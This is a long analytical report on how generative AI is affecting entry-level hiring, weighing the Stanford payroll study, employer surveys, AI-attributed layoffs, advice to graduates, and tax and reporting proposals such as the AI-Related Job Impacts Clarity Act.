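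Other companies have made similar statements. The IBM article reports that McKinsey planned to increase hiring in North America by 12% in 2026, though that figure is not limited to beginners. The outsourcing company Cognizant is expanding entry-level recruitment and taking more liberal arts graduates. In *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*, Fore names Salesforce and IBM as companies investing in young staff. The expert, Andrew McAfee, warns chief executives that cutting entry-level jobs could hurt them later.

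In a September survey by IBM (2026), 71% of human resources chiefs named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI's output as the most essential skill for the workforce. This makes junior jobs harder to rewrite, because people have usually acquired that judgment by doing the work themselves. One Slashdot reader, whose job is now to instruct an AI and review its code, credited their ability to do this to years of writing code and wondered how a student could prepare for the same job.

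Matt Beane, who studies technology management at UC Santa Barbara, founded SkillBench to deal with this. He divides a team's work into small tasks and scores each one on how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns by doing it. The firm can then automate the tasks that teach nothing and keep people doing the ones that teach a lot. An accounting office, for example, might let AI rename and file receipts but have a trainee find out why an account doesn't balance, even if AI could do it faster. Firms that use the method have to give up some speed now, and Beane has not yet shown that many will.

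AI might also shorten the training. According to Slashdot's summary of the Washington Post interview, Brynjolfsson pointed to a company using AI to train young employees more quickly. The summary does not include the company's name or results. The idea is plausible because novices gained the most in the call-center study. But if beginners become useful sooner, a firm could hire more of them or fewer.

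### What employers told surveys

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), an American body for campus recruiters and college career offices, asks employers how many new graduates they plan to hire. NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026*, published in November 2025, reported that employers projected 1.6% more hires than for the previous class. By April 2026 the projection had risen to 5.6%, and to 8.7% among the largest firms (NACE, *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring*, 2026).

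The spring survey ran from 12 February to 17 March and drew 185 respondents, according to Gatta's *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work* (2026). NACE calculated the autumn and spring percentages differently, so the shares of employers are a safer comparison. In the autumn survey, about a quarter of employers planned to hire more graduates. In the spring, 33.7% planned to hire more, 54.9% planned no change and 11.4% planned to hire fewer, according to the slides for the spring update of NACE's *Job Outlook* (2026).

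Only 166 employers answered that question. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points around the 33.7% figure, and this sample was not random because employers chose whether to respond. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Employers who were expanding mostly cited company growth and succession planning, according to NACE's *Employers Expect to Hire 5.6% More New College Graduates This Year*.

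Gatta also reports that employers found new graduates reasonably well prepared, and more than 20% called them very well prepared. That is some evidence against the idea that firms stopped hiring graduates because the pandemic had left them badly educated.

NACE's projection and the Stanford study could both be right, although they seem to conflict. NACE asked about graduates in every field, while the Stanford gap concerns occupations exposed to AI. NACE's figure also covers only new hires, while the study counts people in work. For example, a firm might hire 100 graduates aged 22 in one year, then 90, 80 and 80 in the next three, and keep them all. It would then have 350 early-career workers, aged 22 to 25. If it raised hiring by 5.6% the following year, from 80 to about 84, as the first 100 turned 26, its early-career workforce would still fall by more than 4%, to 334.

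NACE's autumn survey also asked employers whether they were replacing entry-level roles with AI. About 60% said they were not, 25% were unsure and 14% were discussing it, according to Particle.news' *Employers See Weak 2026 Graduate Job Market, Plan Mostly Flat Hiring*. An employer that was letting junior posts lapse one at a time could still honestly say it was not replacing them with AI. As a sign of what employers did rather than what they planned, the same summary reports that full-time postings on Handshake, a job site for students, were more than 16% lower in August 2025 than a year earlier. Applications per job were up 26%.

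ResumeTemplates.com, which provides résumé templates and career advice, reported much gloomier numbers. In its 3 June press release, *ResumeTemplates.com Survey* (2026), the company said that nearly half of hiring managers would train AI instead of hiring 2026 graduates. Three weeks later, in *1 in 4 Hiring Managers Will Cut Back on Hiring* (2026), it put the share cutting graduate hiring at a quarter, about twice NACE's figure. The two results are hard to reconcile, since managers who train AI instead of hiring graduates would presumably be cutting back. The company also has an interest in alarming results because its customers are anxious job seekers, so NACE's survey deserves more weight.

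Chief executives gave the most optimistic answers. IBM's article cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67% of chief executives around the world said AI was increasing entry-level headcount. In a survey of 240 heads of financial companies by the accounting firm EY, which Axios reported in February, 60% expected AI investment to maintain or increase headcount and 28% expected a reduction. The 60% figure doesn't separate those who expected growth from those who expected no change.

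Surveys by public bodies found that AI had almost no effect in either direction. SIEPR's brief cites one by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. In a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, split equally between gains and losses. These results are hard to reconcile with the 67% reported by Teneo, which, unlike the public bodies, sells services to chief executives.

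Executives' answers about headcount are easier to reconcile with the Stanford study because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. They made up about 4% of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022. A typical firm with 1,000 employees would have had about 42 of them, and an 11% fall would remove about five. An executive asked whether AI had changed the firm's headcount could easily say no, even if AI caused the whole decline.

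### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies have increasingly cited AI when announcing layoffs. SIEPR's brief concludes that AI automation may explain some narrow cuts, but that others look like attempts to free up cash for AI investment or to shed staff after overhiring during the pandemic.

Job cuts made to free up cash for AI are easy to confuse with automation. If a software company dismisses 500 people and spends their salaries on computing power, its managers can truthfully say they made the cuts because of AI, even though no AI does the work those people did.

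Managers also have reasons to blame layoffs on AI. Blaming overhiring means admitting a mistake, and blaming weak sales worries investors, but crediting AI makes a company look ahead of its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies with far too many staff. Both have money at stake in AI and may not want it blamed for unemployment, so their skepticism deserves less weight too.

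Even a layoff that AI actually caused would do little to explain the Stanford gap, which comes from lower hiring. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many beginners it hired for each role before and after it introduced an AI tool, and how much work the department handled in each period. If the amount of work held steady but the company stopped hiring beginners, its explanation would be worth taking seriously. IBM could support its opposite claim with the same kind of figures.

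### Brynjolfsson's argument to executives

Brynjolfsson tells executives that the number of jobs AI eliminates is a poor measure of its value. He told McKinsey about a chief financial officer who wanted to better measure the return on AI by checking how far it had reduced headcount in each department. Managers do this, he says, because headcount is the easiest thing to measure. But productivity is output divided by input, and headcount covers only the input. He wants firms to measure quality, customer service, new products and staff turnover too. He calls going straight to efficiency "a little lazy" and says employees will resist a tool if they hear that its purpose is to cut jobs.

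The finance chief's method of counting heads misses gains from extra output, as a hypothetical tax firm shows. The firm has 100 juniors, who each prepare 20 returns a month, or 2,000 in total. AI lets each junior prepare 25. If the firm dismisses 20 juniors who cost $5,000 a month each, the other 80 can still prepare 2,000 returns, and the firm saves $100,000 a month. If it keeps all 100 and sells 500 more returns a month, each bringing in $300 after costs other than pay, it earns an extra $150,000 a month. The finance chief would record a gain of $100,000 for the first choice and nothing for the second.

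The second choice works only if the firm can sell the extra returns. The number of juniors it needs depends on whether demand grows faster than output per junior:

| Returns sold per month | Growth in demand | Juniors needed, at 25 returns each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 80 |
| 2,200 | 10% | 88 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 50% | 120 |

A lower price might bring in customers, but probably not enough to keep all 100 juniors busy. If juniors' pay is half the cost of a tax return, using a fifth less of their time cuts the total cost by 10%, before the firm has paid for the AI. A 10% price cut would then have to raise sales by 25%. People don't file more tax returns because the price falls, and if the firm takes clients from a rival, the rival needs fewer juniors. Lower prices are more likely to create enough extra work in software, because many companies want programs that they have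 never been able to afford.

Brynjolfsson emphasizes new products and better service because they can raise demand without a price cut, but they don't necessarily create work for beginners. Suppose the tax firm grows by 50%, but half of that growth is tax planning that only experienced staff can do. It now prepares 2,500 returns and needs 100 juniors, instead of the 120 it would need if all the growth were in returns. If all the growth is in tax planning, it needs only 80, the same as if it hadn't grown.

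Brynjolfsson told the Post that a firm can use AI to increase both employment and productivity, and some evidence supports him. SIEPR's brief cites a study in which employment at companies that adopted AI grew by 10% over the following two years, mainly at those that spent the most on it per employee. But fast-growing companies may be quicker to buy AI. The 10% also covers staff at every level, so junior jobs could have fallen while total employment grew, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink found in their data from 41 countries.

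## What graduates were advised to do

A graduating Stanford senior asked Brynjolfsson whether her generation was "doomed". She had no job lined up, and she had friends in the same position. Brynjolfsson, who had seen the payroll data, did not dismiss the question, but he told McKinsey that he tried to give her some hope. He said that AI is destroying a lot of jobs but also creating opportunities, and that graduates will have to pursue them more aggressively and be "the creator", because nobody will hand them a job description.

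Business Today retold the story and drew career advice from the rest of the interview. The magazine reported that technical expertise alone won't be enough and that workers will need initiative, creativity, leadership and the ability to direct teams of AI agents. It didn't mention that most of this came in response to a question from McKinsey's interviewer about what skills children will need in the future. Brynjolfsson replied that he thinks less about specific skills than about knowing what you want to do. He expects almost everyone to manage "a fleet of agents" eventually, but he didn't say that employers demand this of applicants in 2026.

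Graduates also got advice from three economists at a Stanford summit in March 2026, from university career offices, and from employers answering surveys. Most of this advice came before the August revision, and much of it addressed general worry about AI rather than the Stanford study.

### Learning to use AI

Harvard's career office recommended an article by Kathryn Diaz, who heads human resources at Cognizant. The office told graduates in its summary, *How AI is changing the nature of entry level work*, that adaptability, learning speed and "AI fluency" matter more than ever.

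Employers say much the same. NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025) reported that 13.3% of jobs required AI skills in the autumn of 2025. By spring, more than a third of entry-level jobs did, according to NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025*. But NACE found that only 16.5% of job descriptions mentioned AI skills in the spring, up from 10.5%. Either many employers want AI skills without listing them in job descriptions, or "require" is too strong a word. The spring survey was small, and its sponsor, Jobscan, sells résumé tools.

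Two experiments tested more directly whether AI skills help people get interviews, with different results. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed recruiters pairs of invented CVs and asked which candidate they would invite. In *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent applications to real employers in Britain and randomly added AI qualifications to some.

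| | Stephany and colleagues | Firpo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August and September 2025 | 2021 |
| Who decided | 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the US | British employers with real vacancies |
| Size | 22,195 choices between two CVs | 1,185 applications |
| Candidates | Aged about 32 or 60, with several years' experience | Applicants for posts asking for a year's experience at most |
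| Effect of AI skills on interviews | 8 to 15 percentage points higher | No significant difference overall |

In the experiment by Stephany and colleagues, recruiters chose candidates with an AI certificate from a technology company 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected between equal candidates if AI skills made no difference. The advantage was largest for software engineers. It almost disappeared for graphic designers who listed AI skills without a certificate, and it was small among recruiters who rarely used AI themselves. Certificates generally added little to listing the skills, except for office assistants without a bachelor's degree, who gained most from a university certificate.

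These results probably overstate what a new graduate can expect. The recruiters had to invite one of the two candidates, whereas a real employer can turn down both, and the candidates already had experience. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, paid for the research through its AI Economy Institute.

The British experiment used the right kind of applicant and real employers, but it took place before ChatGPT was released. A blog post, *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), gives the results by field. In marketing, 16% of applications with AI qualifications led to an interview invitation, compared with 7% of those without. In engineering, the figures were 10% and 4%. The qualifications had no significant effect in finance, human resources, IT or logistics.

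Neither difference in invitations is significant at the 5% level, though the differences in both fields are significant when any positive reply is counted. The post warns against reading much into this because the researchers made many comparisons. There were twelve in total, two measures for each of six fields. Even if AI qualifications made no difference, two or more of twelve independent comparisons would pass the 5% threshold about one time in eight.

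Nobody has yet shown that AI skills raise a new graduate's chance of being hired today. The closest test may be an experiment that Cao et al. (2026) registered in *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*. They planned to send fictitious job applications between February and August 2026 and count the replies.

The evidence for using AI to write applications is also weak. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, describes two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without producing more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages that recruiters care least about. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that an AI tool made letters fit the job better. It may also have brought applicants more replies, but the evidence for that was inconsistent.

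Directing a fleet of agents is harder still for a beginner. When McKinsey asked Brynjolfsson for an example of AI amplifying people's work, he described senior software developers, who define a problem, set agents to work on it and evaluate the results. A graduate can learn to start the agents in an afternoon, but judging their work usually takes experience.

### Getting experience and using judgment

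In *Breaking Down the Data* (2026), the University of Florida's career office told advising staff that students who have relevant experience and can explain their skills will be better placed. The post draws on NACE surveys in which employers stress work and practical learning during college. NACE adds that the best way to prepare for an interview is to have examples ready of using a skill to solve a problem.

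The Stanford findings on tacit knowledge give this advice limited support. They concern mid-career and senior workers, whose advantage Brynjolfsson attributes to "tricks of the trade" in an article posted by Ohio State University (2026). A ten-week internship, about a fifth of a working year, may teach a student a few of those tricks, but the study can't show whether it teaches enough to matter.

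Experience also seems to protect some workers less than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where few people have degrees, employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI diverged for workers up to age 30, many of whom have been working for a decade.

An internship may help for the simpler reason that an employer sees the student work before offering a job. But students who win internships may be stronger candidates anyway, so comparing their later success with other students' could exaggerate the benefit. A fair test would be to send out pairs of applications that differ only in the internship, as Firpo's team did with AI qualifications.

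The bigger difficulty is getting experience at all. *New Grads Struggle As Employers Raise The Bar For Entry-Level Jobs* (Michelle, 2026) reports recent graduates' complaints that employers require years of experience even for entry-level jobs. Firms also have less reason to take on interns once AI does the routine work. Students who do find internships may be able to follow the advice to gain experience and to learn to use AI at the same time, since nearly 60% of employers in NACE's spring survey said they give interns projects that use AI.

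Graduates were advised to develop judgment and interpersonal skills. At the Stanford summit, the economist Chad Jones told young workers to look for the "weak links" in a job, the steps that AI can't do and that hold up everything else. McEntarfer told them never to underestimate the value of getting things done for the boss. Both tips appear in SIEPR's report on the event, *AI’s on the job*. An April essay in Fortune (2026) describes office work as moving from execution toward judgment and oversight. In December, a survey found that employers value human skills above proficiency with AI tools (Michelle, 2026, *Contrary To Popular Belief, Employers Value Human Skills Over AI Expertise*).

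Jones's tip is sensible, but beginners rarely get to choose which steps of a job they do. Social skills are no guarantee either, because young workers have lost ground in customer service, where the job is dealing with people.

Firpo's team also surveyed more than 700 people with hiring experience, who took an AI qualification as a sign of stronger technical skills but weaker social skills. An applicant might therefore benefit from combining the two kinds of advice and listing evidence of teamwork next to an AI course.

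### Choosing a field where AI helps

At the summit, Brynjolfsson advised using AI to learn, not just to automate. In support of this advice, SIEPR reported that employment is falling among workers who use AI to automate tasks and growing among those who use it to learn new skills. Stanford University's *How to prepare as AI reshapes the workforce* repeats the claim.

The Stanford study doesn't show that using AI as a tutor protects a graduate's job prospects, because it compares occupations rather than individual workers. A young programmer who uses Claude only as a tutor still works in a field where many people ask it to write the code. Using AI this way may help graduates learn, but the employment figures are only evidence about which occupation to choose.

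For that choice, the study gives clearer evidence about what to avoid than about what to look for. Early-career employment fell in the occupations with the heaviest use of AI for automation. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, writes that jobs where AI mostly helps people, such as management and repairs, have seen "robust employment growth". In the raw figures, early-career employment grew fast in the fifth of occupations with the most complementary use. But the pattern across the other groups is uneven, and the link between complementary use and growth doesn't hold up once the economists account for other kinds of use.

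*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research that found a similar pattern in job advertisements, with demand falling in occupations prone to automation and rising in those where AI assists people. Where demand rose, employers also sought more complex skills than before, so some of the new demand may be for experienced people.

First-year students have a further problem because their job search is four years away, and a field where AI mostly assists people in 2026 may look different in 2030. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* uses an exposure score that changes with each generation of AI, from chatbots to agents, because an occupation's exposure changes over time.

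### What the gap means for one accountant and one nurse

Some advisers gave students the wrong figure to plan with. Amherst College's Loeb Center's *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect on young workers* told them that young workers in AI-exposed roles had seen "a 13% employment drop between 2022 and 2026". The 13% comes from data that end in July 2025, and it describes a decline relative to less exposed jobs. The think tank AEI had it nearly right a year earlier. In AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025), employment growth for early-career workers in exposed roles lags 13% behind that of their peers. (AEI calls them young college graduates, but the study includes people without degrees.)

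Even the right figure doesn't measure a student's chance of finding work. Suppose one student is about to graduate in accounting and another in nursing. Accountants are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and registered nurses are in the middle fifth. In the invented town below, the numbers of young accountants and nurses have changed exactly as the Stanford study's two groups did, so there are 19% fewer young accountants than there would be if their number had kept pace with that of young nurses.

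| Invented figures | Accounting | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22 to 25, November 2022 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Workers aged 22 to 25, June 2026 | 890 | 1,100 |
| First jobs on offer in 2026 | 210 | 290 |
| Chance of a job with 300 applicants in each field | 70% | 97% |
| Chance if 50 accounting students had chosen nursing instead | 84% | 83% |

The gap is 19% in both of the last two rows, but the accountant's prospects are far worse than the nurse's in one and slightly better in the other. The gap compares how many people have jobs, while a student's chance of finding one depends on how many jobs are open and how many others want them.

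The real groups are also much broader than two occupations, and employment trends varied within each. The nurse's group includes cooks and cleaners, whose employment is a poor guide to hiring in hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of research on finance jobs, warns against presenting the 13% as a forecast for accounting, because the result is not specific to finance. The review adds that firms may respond to AI by shrinking their junior teams, or by keeping the teams and doing more work.

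The evidence for nursing is better, since *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found that young people's employment in health care held up. That doesn't make nursing the right choice for someone who would hate it, and an accounting graduate would need another course of study and a license to switch. Applying to a different kind of employer requires neither. An accounting graduate whom the banks have turned down could reasonably try hospitals and local government, since national figures up to 2024 showed that young people's employment in exposed jobs was growing there.

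### Studying further

Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst, says the American plan of studying for 22 years and working for 40 "is broken". *The typical American plan to study for 22 years* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that McKinsey's chief also thinks learning can't stop with a degree. These views support learning throughout a career, but they don't settle whether a 22-year-old should start a master's degree this autumn.

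The Stanford results on education are based on the share of graduates in each occupation. They don't compare graduates with non-graduates, or people who have a master's with people who don't, so the shrinking of early-career employment in graduate occupations doesn't mean that a person would be better off without a degree. But young workers fared much the same across graduate occupations, however exposed the occupation was to AI. A student who takes another degree to move from one graduate occupation to another may therefore find early-career employment shrinking there too.

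Another worry is that students are learning things that AI can now do, such as writing and coding. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested this with 3 million course syllabi and the LinkedIn profiles of about 1.26 million graduates. They scored each degree program by how closely its courses matched tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT came out, graduates of programs with a close match found work slightly faster, whereas they should have taken longer if AI had made their courses worthless. Those who entered highly exposed occupations were also paid slightly more than other entrants.

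One standard deviation more of such coursework was associated with a job search only 0.024 standard deviations shorter, a tiny difference that only a very large sample can detect. The syllabi end in 2017, the data omit people who found no job within three years, and students choose their own courses. Frank and colleagues say the result isn't causal. The result is still a reason not to drop a subject merely because AI is good at it.

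A business degree used to be a common way out of a bad job market. In *Gen Z's hiring hell is real*, Fore (2026) suggests that this may no longer work. Fore bases this on a survey of 600 recruiters, in which a third of employers said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI.

A two-year degree is partly a bet that hiring will have improved by the time it ends. That would be a good bet if interest rates or general caution were holding employers back, but a poor one if AI is the cause and keeps improving. The student also gives up two years of practical experience, which has somewhat better evidence behind it. Further study makes most sense when it leads to an occupation that requires it, such as when an accountant retrains as a nurse.

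### Creating one's own work

Brynjolfsson's advice to be "the creator" goes beyond showing initiative at work. He told McKinsey that a small group can now do far more with AI, and that the idea of one person running a billion-dollar business is only somewhat exaggerated.

His own study offers little support for this as a plan for graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that applications to start businesses in the US are well above their level before the pandemic. But an application is not an income, and very few of these businesses attract venture capital. The economists also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have fewer staff than others, and that their staff are more technical and more *senior*. Founding a company seems to reward experience too. (Graduates who work for themselves don't appear in the study's figures, so some of the missing young workers could be doing so successfully.)

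When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged a graduating class to use its agency to shape the future of AI, the audience didn't believe him, according to Tech Policy Press. The publication blamed this disbelief on other technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

### Whether advice can create openings

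The main objection to all this advice is that it can change who gets the jobs but not how many there are. In the invented town, 600 students compete for 500 first jobs. If 50 of them move from accounting to nursing, the odds in the two fields even out, but 100 students are still left without a job.

The CV experiment has the same problem. Recruiters always invited one of two candidates, so every interview a candidate gained by listing AI skills was one the other candidate lost. If both had listed the same skills, each would have had a 50% chance of being invited. The first graduates to follow the advice may gain an advantage, but later ones may need to follow it just to keep up.

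Some advice could leave graduates worse off as a group. The Tilburg researchers conclude that when everyone can produce a polished letter, employers learn less from letters about who is good, and good matches become harder to make. Meanwhile, job postings on Handshake in the spring of 2026 were 2% lower than a year earlier and 12% lower than before the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).

The objection fails where jobs are going unfilled. If the town's hospitals had 350 first jobs for nurses and only 300 applicants, the 50 students who switched would fill the empty posts, and 50 more people would be in work. Advice about which field to enter can therefore raise total employment, which advice about CVs can't do. In the ADP sample, though, growth in less exposed occupations has not fully made up for the decline in exposed ones.

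Brynjolfsson thinks people who use AI well will create new products and services, and he points out that wages and employment grew through earlier waves of technology. Employers seem to share some of this optimism. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers raised their estimates but didn't change their hiring plans, because they expected higher productivity, new kinds of roles and more training.

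Those are expectations, though, and new demand won't necessarily reach beginners. If a graduate uses AI to build a successful product, the company's first hires may well be experienced engineers. Any junior jobs it creates will probably come several years later, too late for people graduating now.

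## Policy proposals

Laws and taxes might do more than career advice to create entry-level jobs. No proposal below has a known link to the August 2026 revision of the Stanford study. Most came before it, and the later ones build on older plans or respond to unemployment, which the study doesn't measure. The clearest example of a proposal that cites the study came in July, when Ravi Pokharna, a think tank director, used its earlier results to call for a real-time "labour market observatory" in India.

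### What the authors ask for

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose no legislation in their summary of the revision. They offer faster measurement, through the monthly Canaries Dashboard and the Lab's other trackers, because they don't know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse". The first version of the study came out almost three years after ChatGPT. A monthly series would reveal a similar change much sooner, but it would not explain the change.

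The authors have not yet proposed an education or training program that a legislature could pass. Chandar is studying which workers would find it hardest to adjust if AI changes hiring, where to target support, and how AI could make it easier to learn new things. It is sensible to study these questions before proposing a program.

In an August interview with the Washington Post, Brynjolfsson called US tax policy "very skewed toward favoring capital versus labor". He said the federal government was in effect guiding managers to replace workers with machines.

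### The tax claim, worked through

The usual evidence for this claim is a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, so the argument predates both ChatGPT and the Stanford study. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), an October summary of the paper, puts the effective tax on labor at 25.5% and on software and equipment at 5%. The software rate was about 20% in 2000 and 10% in the 2010s. Roughly half of the decline came from rules that let firms write off investment sooner. From 2017, firms could deduct the full cost of software in the first year. That allowance began to shrink after 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in 2025.

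In this simplified example, a firm can give the same work to a junior accountant or to software. Each effective rate is the share of the firm's spending that goes to the government.

| Invented costs, per year | Junior accountant | Software |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker or the software's supplier needs after tax | $59,600 | $70,000 |
| Tax | $20,400 | $3,684 |
| **Cost to the firm** | **$80,000** | **$73,684** |

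The software costs $10,400 more to provide, yet the firm saves about $6,300 by choosing it. If the two tax rates were equal, the firm would hire the accountant. At the present rates, the firm prefers the software until its pre-tax cost exceeds $76,000, which is 27.5% more than the accountant's take-home pay.

Acemoglu and his co-authors call for taxing labor at about 18% and capital at about 27%, which in their model would raise employment by 4%. If current rates stay in place, they favor a tax on automation of about 10%, so that a firm would replace a worker only if doing so cut the cost of the task by more than that. In the example, the software cuts the cost by 7.9%, so the accountant would keep the job.

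Brynjolfsson's claim is right about the direction of the bias, but several parts of the calculation are open to dispute.

The comparison in the table depends partly on who bears the tax. The employer's own share of payroll tax is 7.65% of pay, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000. The worker pays most of the rest, which raises the firm's costs only if workers hold out for higher pay to make up for it. Many economists think that workers mostly accept lower take-home pay instead. If they do, the firm has much less reason to prefer software than the table suggests. The firm can also deduct wages in full, just as it can now deduct software.

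The labor rate also depends on what counts as a tax. Losing means-tested benefits by taking a job works like a tax, and including that loss raises the rate to 33.5%. But payroll tax earns workers a claim to a public pension, so part of it is closer to saving. The 25.5% rate is an average, and new graduates usually pay a lower rate of income tax than senior colleagues, so the bias against juniors is probably smaller than the bias against workers in general.

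Economists also disagree about how heavily to tax capital. The traditional case for light taxes is that investment makes workers more productive and eventually better paid. Acemoglu's team answers that tax cuts on capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 for each job they created, while cutting labor taxes would have cost less than $46,000 per job. These figures depend on a model's assumptions, made before firms had language models, about how easily machines replace people.

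Lost revenue is a further obstacle to cutting taxes on labor. These taxes bring in two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief for the research organization RAND. Even a small cut would therefore cost the government a lot of money, which it would need to raise elsewhere.

Tax also poorly explains the timing of the Stanford gap. Software's big tax advantage dates from 2017, and the gap kept widening while the write-off was shrinking. A general payroll tax cut would lower the cost of a 45-year-old manager and a 23-year-old analyst by the same share of their pay. It would particularly help beginners in exposed jobs only where firms are choosing between a beginner and software.

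### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, a month before the revision, Brynjolfsson and three other researchers released a short public statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The other organizers were Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluator METR. The press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), doesn't mention the Stanford study.

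The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity (Forbes, 2026). They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of far more powerful AI and to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it toward complementing people. The quotation is from *We Must Act Now* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's notice that its directors had signed the statement.

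The call for action does not propose a specific tax, bill or program, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. Acemoglu, who wants to redirect AI, could sign alongside the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Reporters noticed that the statement was vague. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, took it as an admission that the profession was "flying blind" and observed that it didn't claim to have answers. The technology newsletter Platformer called it the loudest warning yet about AI and jobs, and asked what anyone should do about it. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Platformer also compared it with a Wall Street Journal survey from the month before, in which half of 16 leading economists expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. The statement and the survey don't contradict each other, since an economist can expect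 no net change and still want preparations in case that turns out wrong.

Brynjolfsson repeated the slogan in his August interview, saying "we must act now to address this gap". He probably meant the gap between what AI can do and what economists understand about it, which is how he used the word in July. His three points in the interview also match those of the July statement, in the same order. Readers could easily think he meant the employment gap, because the 19% figure was only a week old.

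### Making firms report what AI does to jobs

The bill most closely related to the Stanford finding is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 November 2025, after the first version of the study and nine months before the revision. The bill doesn't cite the study. It went to the Senate's labor committee and was still there in June 2026.

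Senators Warner and Hawley presented their bill as a way of counting layoffs. In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), Warner promised a clear picture of "what jobs are being eliminated". A count of layoffs would miss the employment gap in the Stanford study, because that gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. A firm that replaced only half of its departing junior staff and dismissed nobody would report no layoffs.

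The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off or hired substantially because of AI, how many were in retraining because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled because AI had taken over the work. The Labor Department would decide which private companies also had to report.

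The count of unfilled posts is the useful one, but it has three holes:

- It covers only posts that somebody held at some point in the previous quarter. If a junior leaves in January and the firm decides in August not to replace them, the post drops out of the count.
- It leaves out posts that a growing firm would once have created. Growth that didn't happen accounts for nearly half of the Stanford shortfall, and even perfect reporting of unfilled posts would miss it.
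- It requires an industry code but not an occupation, an age or a level of seniority. An unfilled post for a finance director would look the same as one for a trainee. The Labor Department could ask for more detail, and it would need to.

Firms would also have to judge whether a decision was "substantially due to" AI, a phrase that could lead to lawsuits, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3108 (119th) Bill Overview*. A manager who cut graduate hiring because sales were weak and the new software was good may not know which reason mattered more. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills by a research group on AI policy, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Unfilled posts are even harder to attribute to AI, because there is no dismissal to explain.

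Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, calls for job forecasts with margins of uncertainty and better disclosures under the law requiring employers to give notice of mass layoffs. The forecasts could help students choose a course, but the layoff disclosures would not show a slow fall in hiring.

Reporting under Warner's second bill, from April 2026, would be voluntary. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a process for submitting combined data, going back up to two years, on the tasks people use AI for, where they use it and how that changes. This could give researchers more than the records from a single AI company that the Stanford economists used. But companies with embarrassing figures could choose not to submit data.

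New York's legislature has gone furthest with its AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. In late August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

### Paying firms to hire or train

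A subsidy acts on hiring directly, which reporting doesn't. The difficulty is that the government can't tell which hires it has caused.

If a firm plans to hire 80 juniors and a subsidy of $5,000 per junior leads it to hire 88, the government pays $440,000 for eight extra hires, or $55,000 each, because the other 80 would have been hired anyway. If the firm also hired 80 last year, paying only for hires above that number would cut the cost to $40,000. But a firm that was about to cut its intake from 80 to 60, the kind of firm the Stanford study describes, would then get nothing for keeping it at 70. A subsidy with an age limit could also lead firms to choose a 25-year-old over a 26-year-old without hiring anyone extra.

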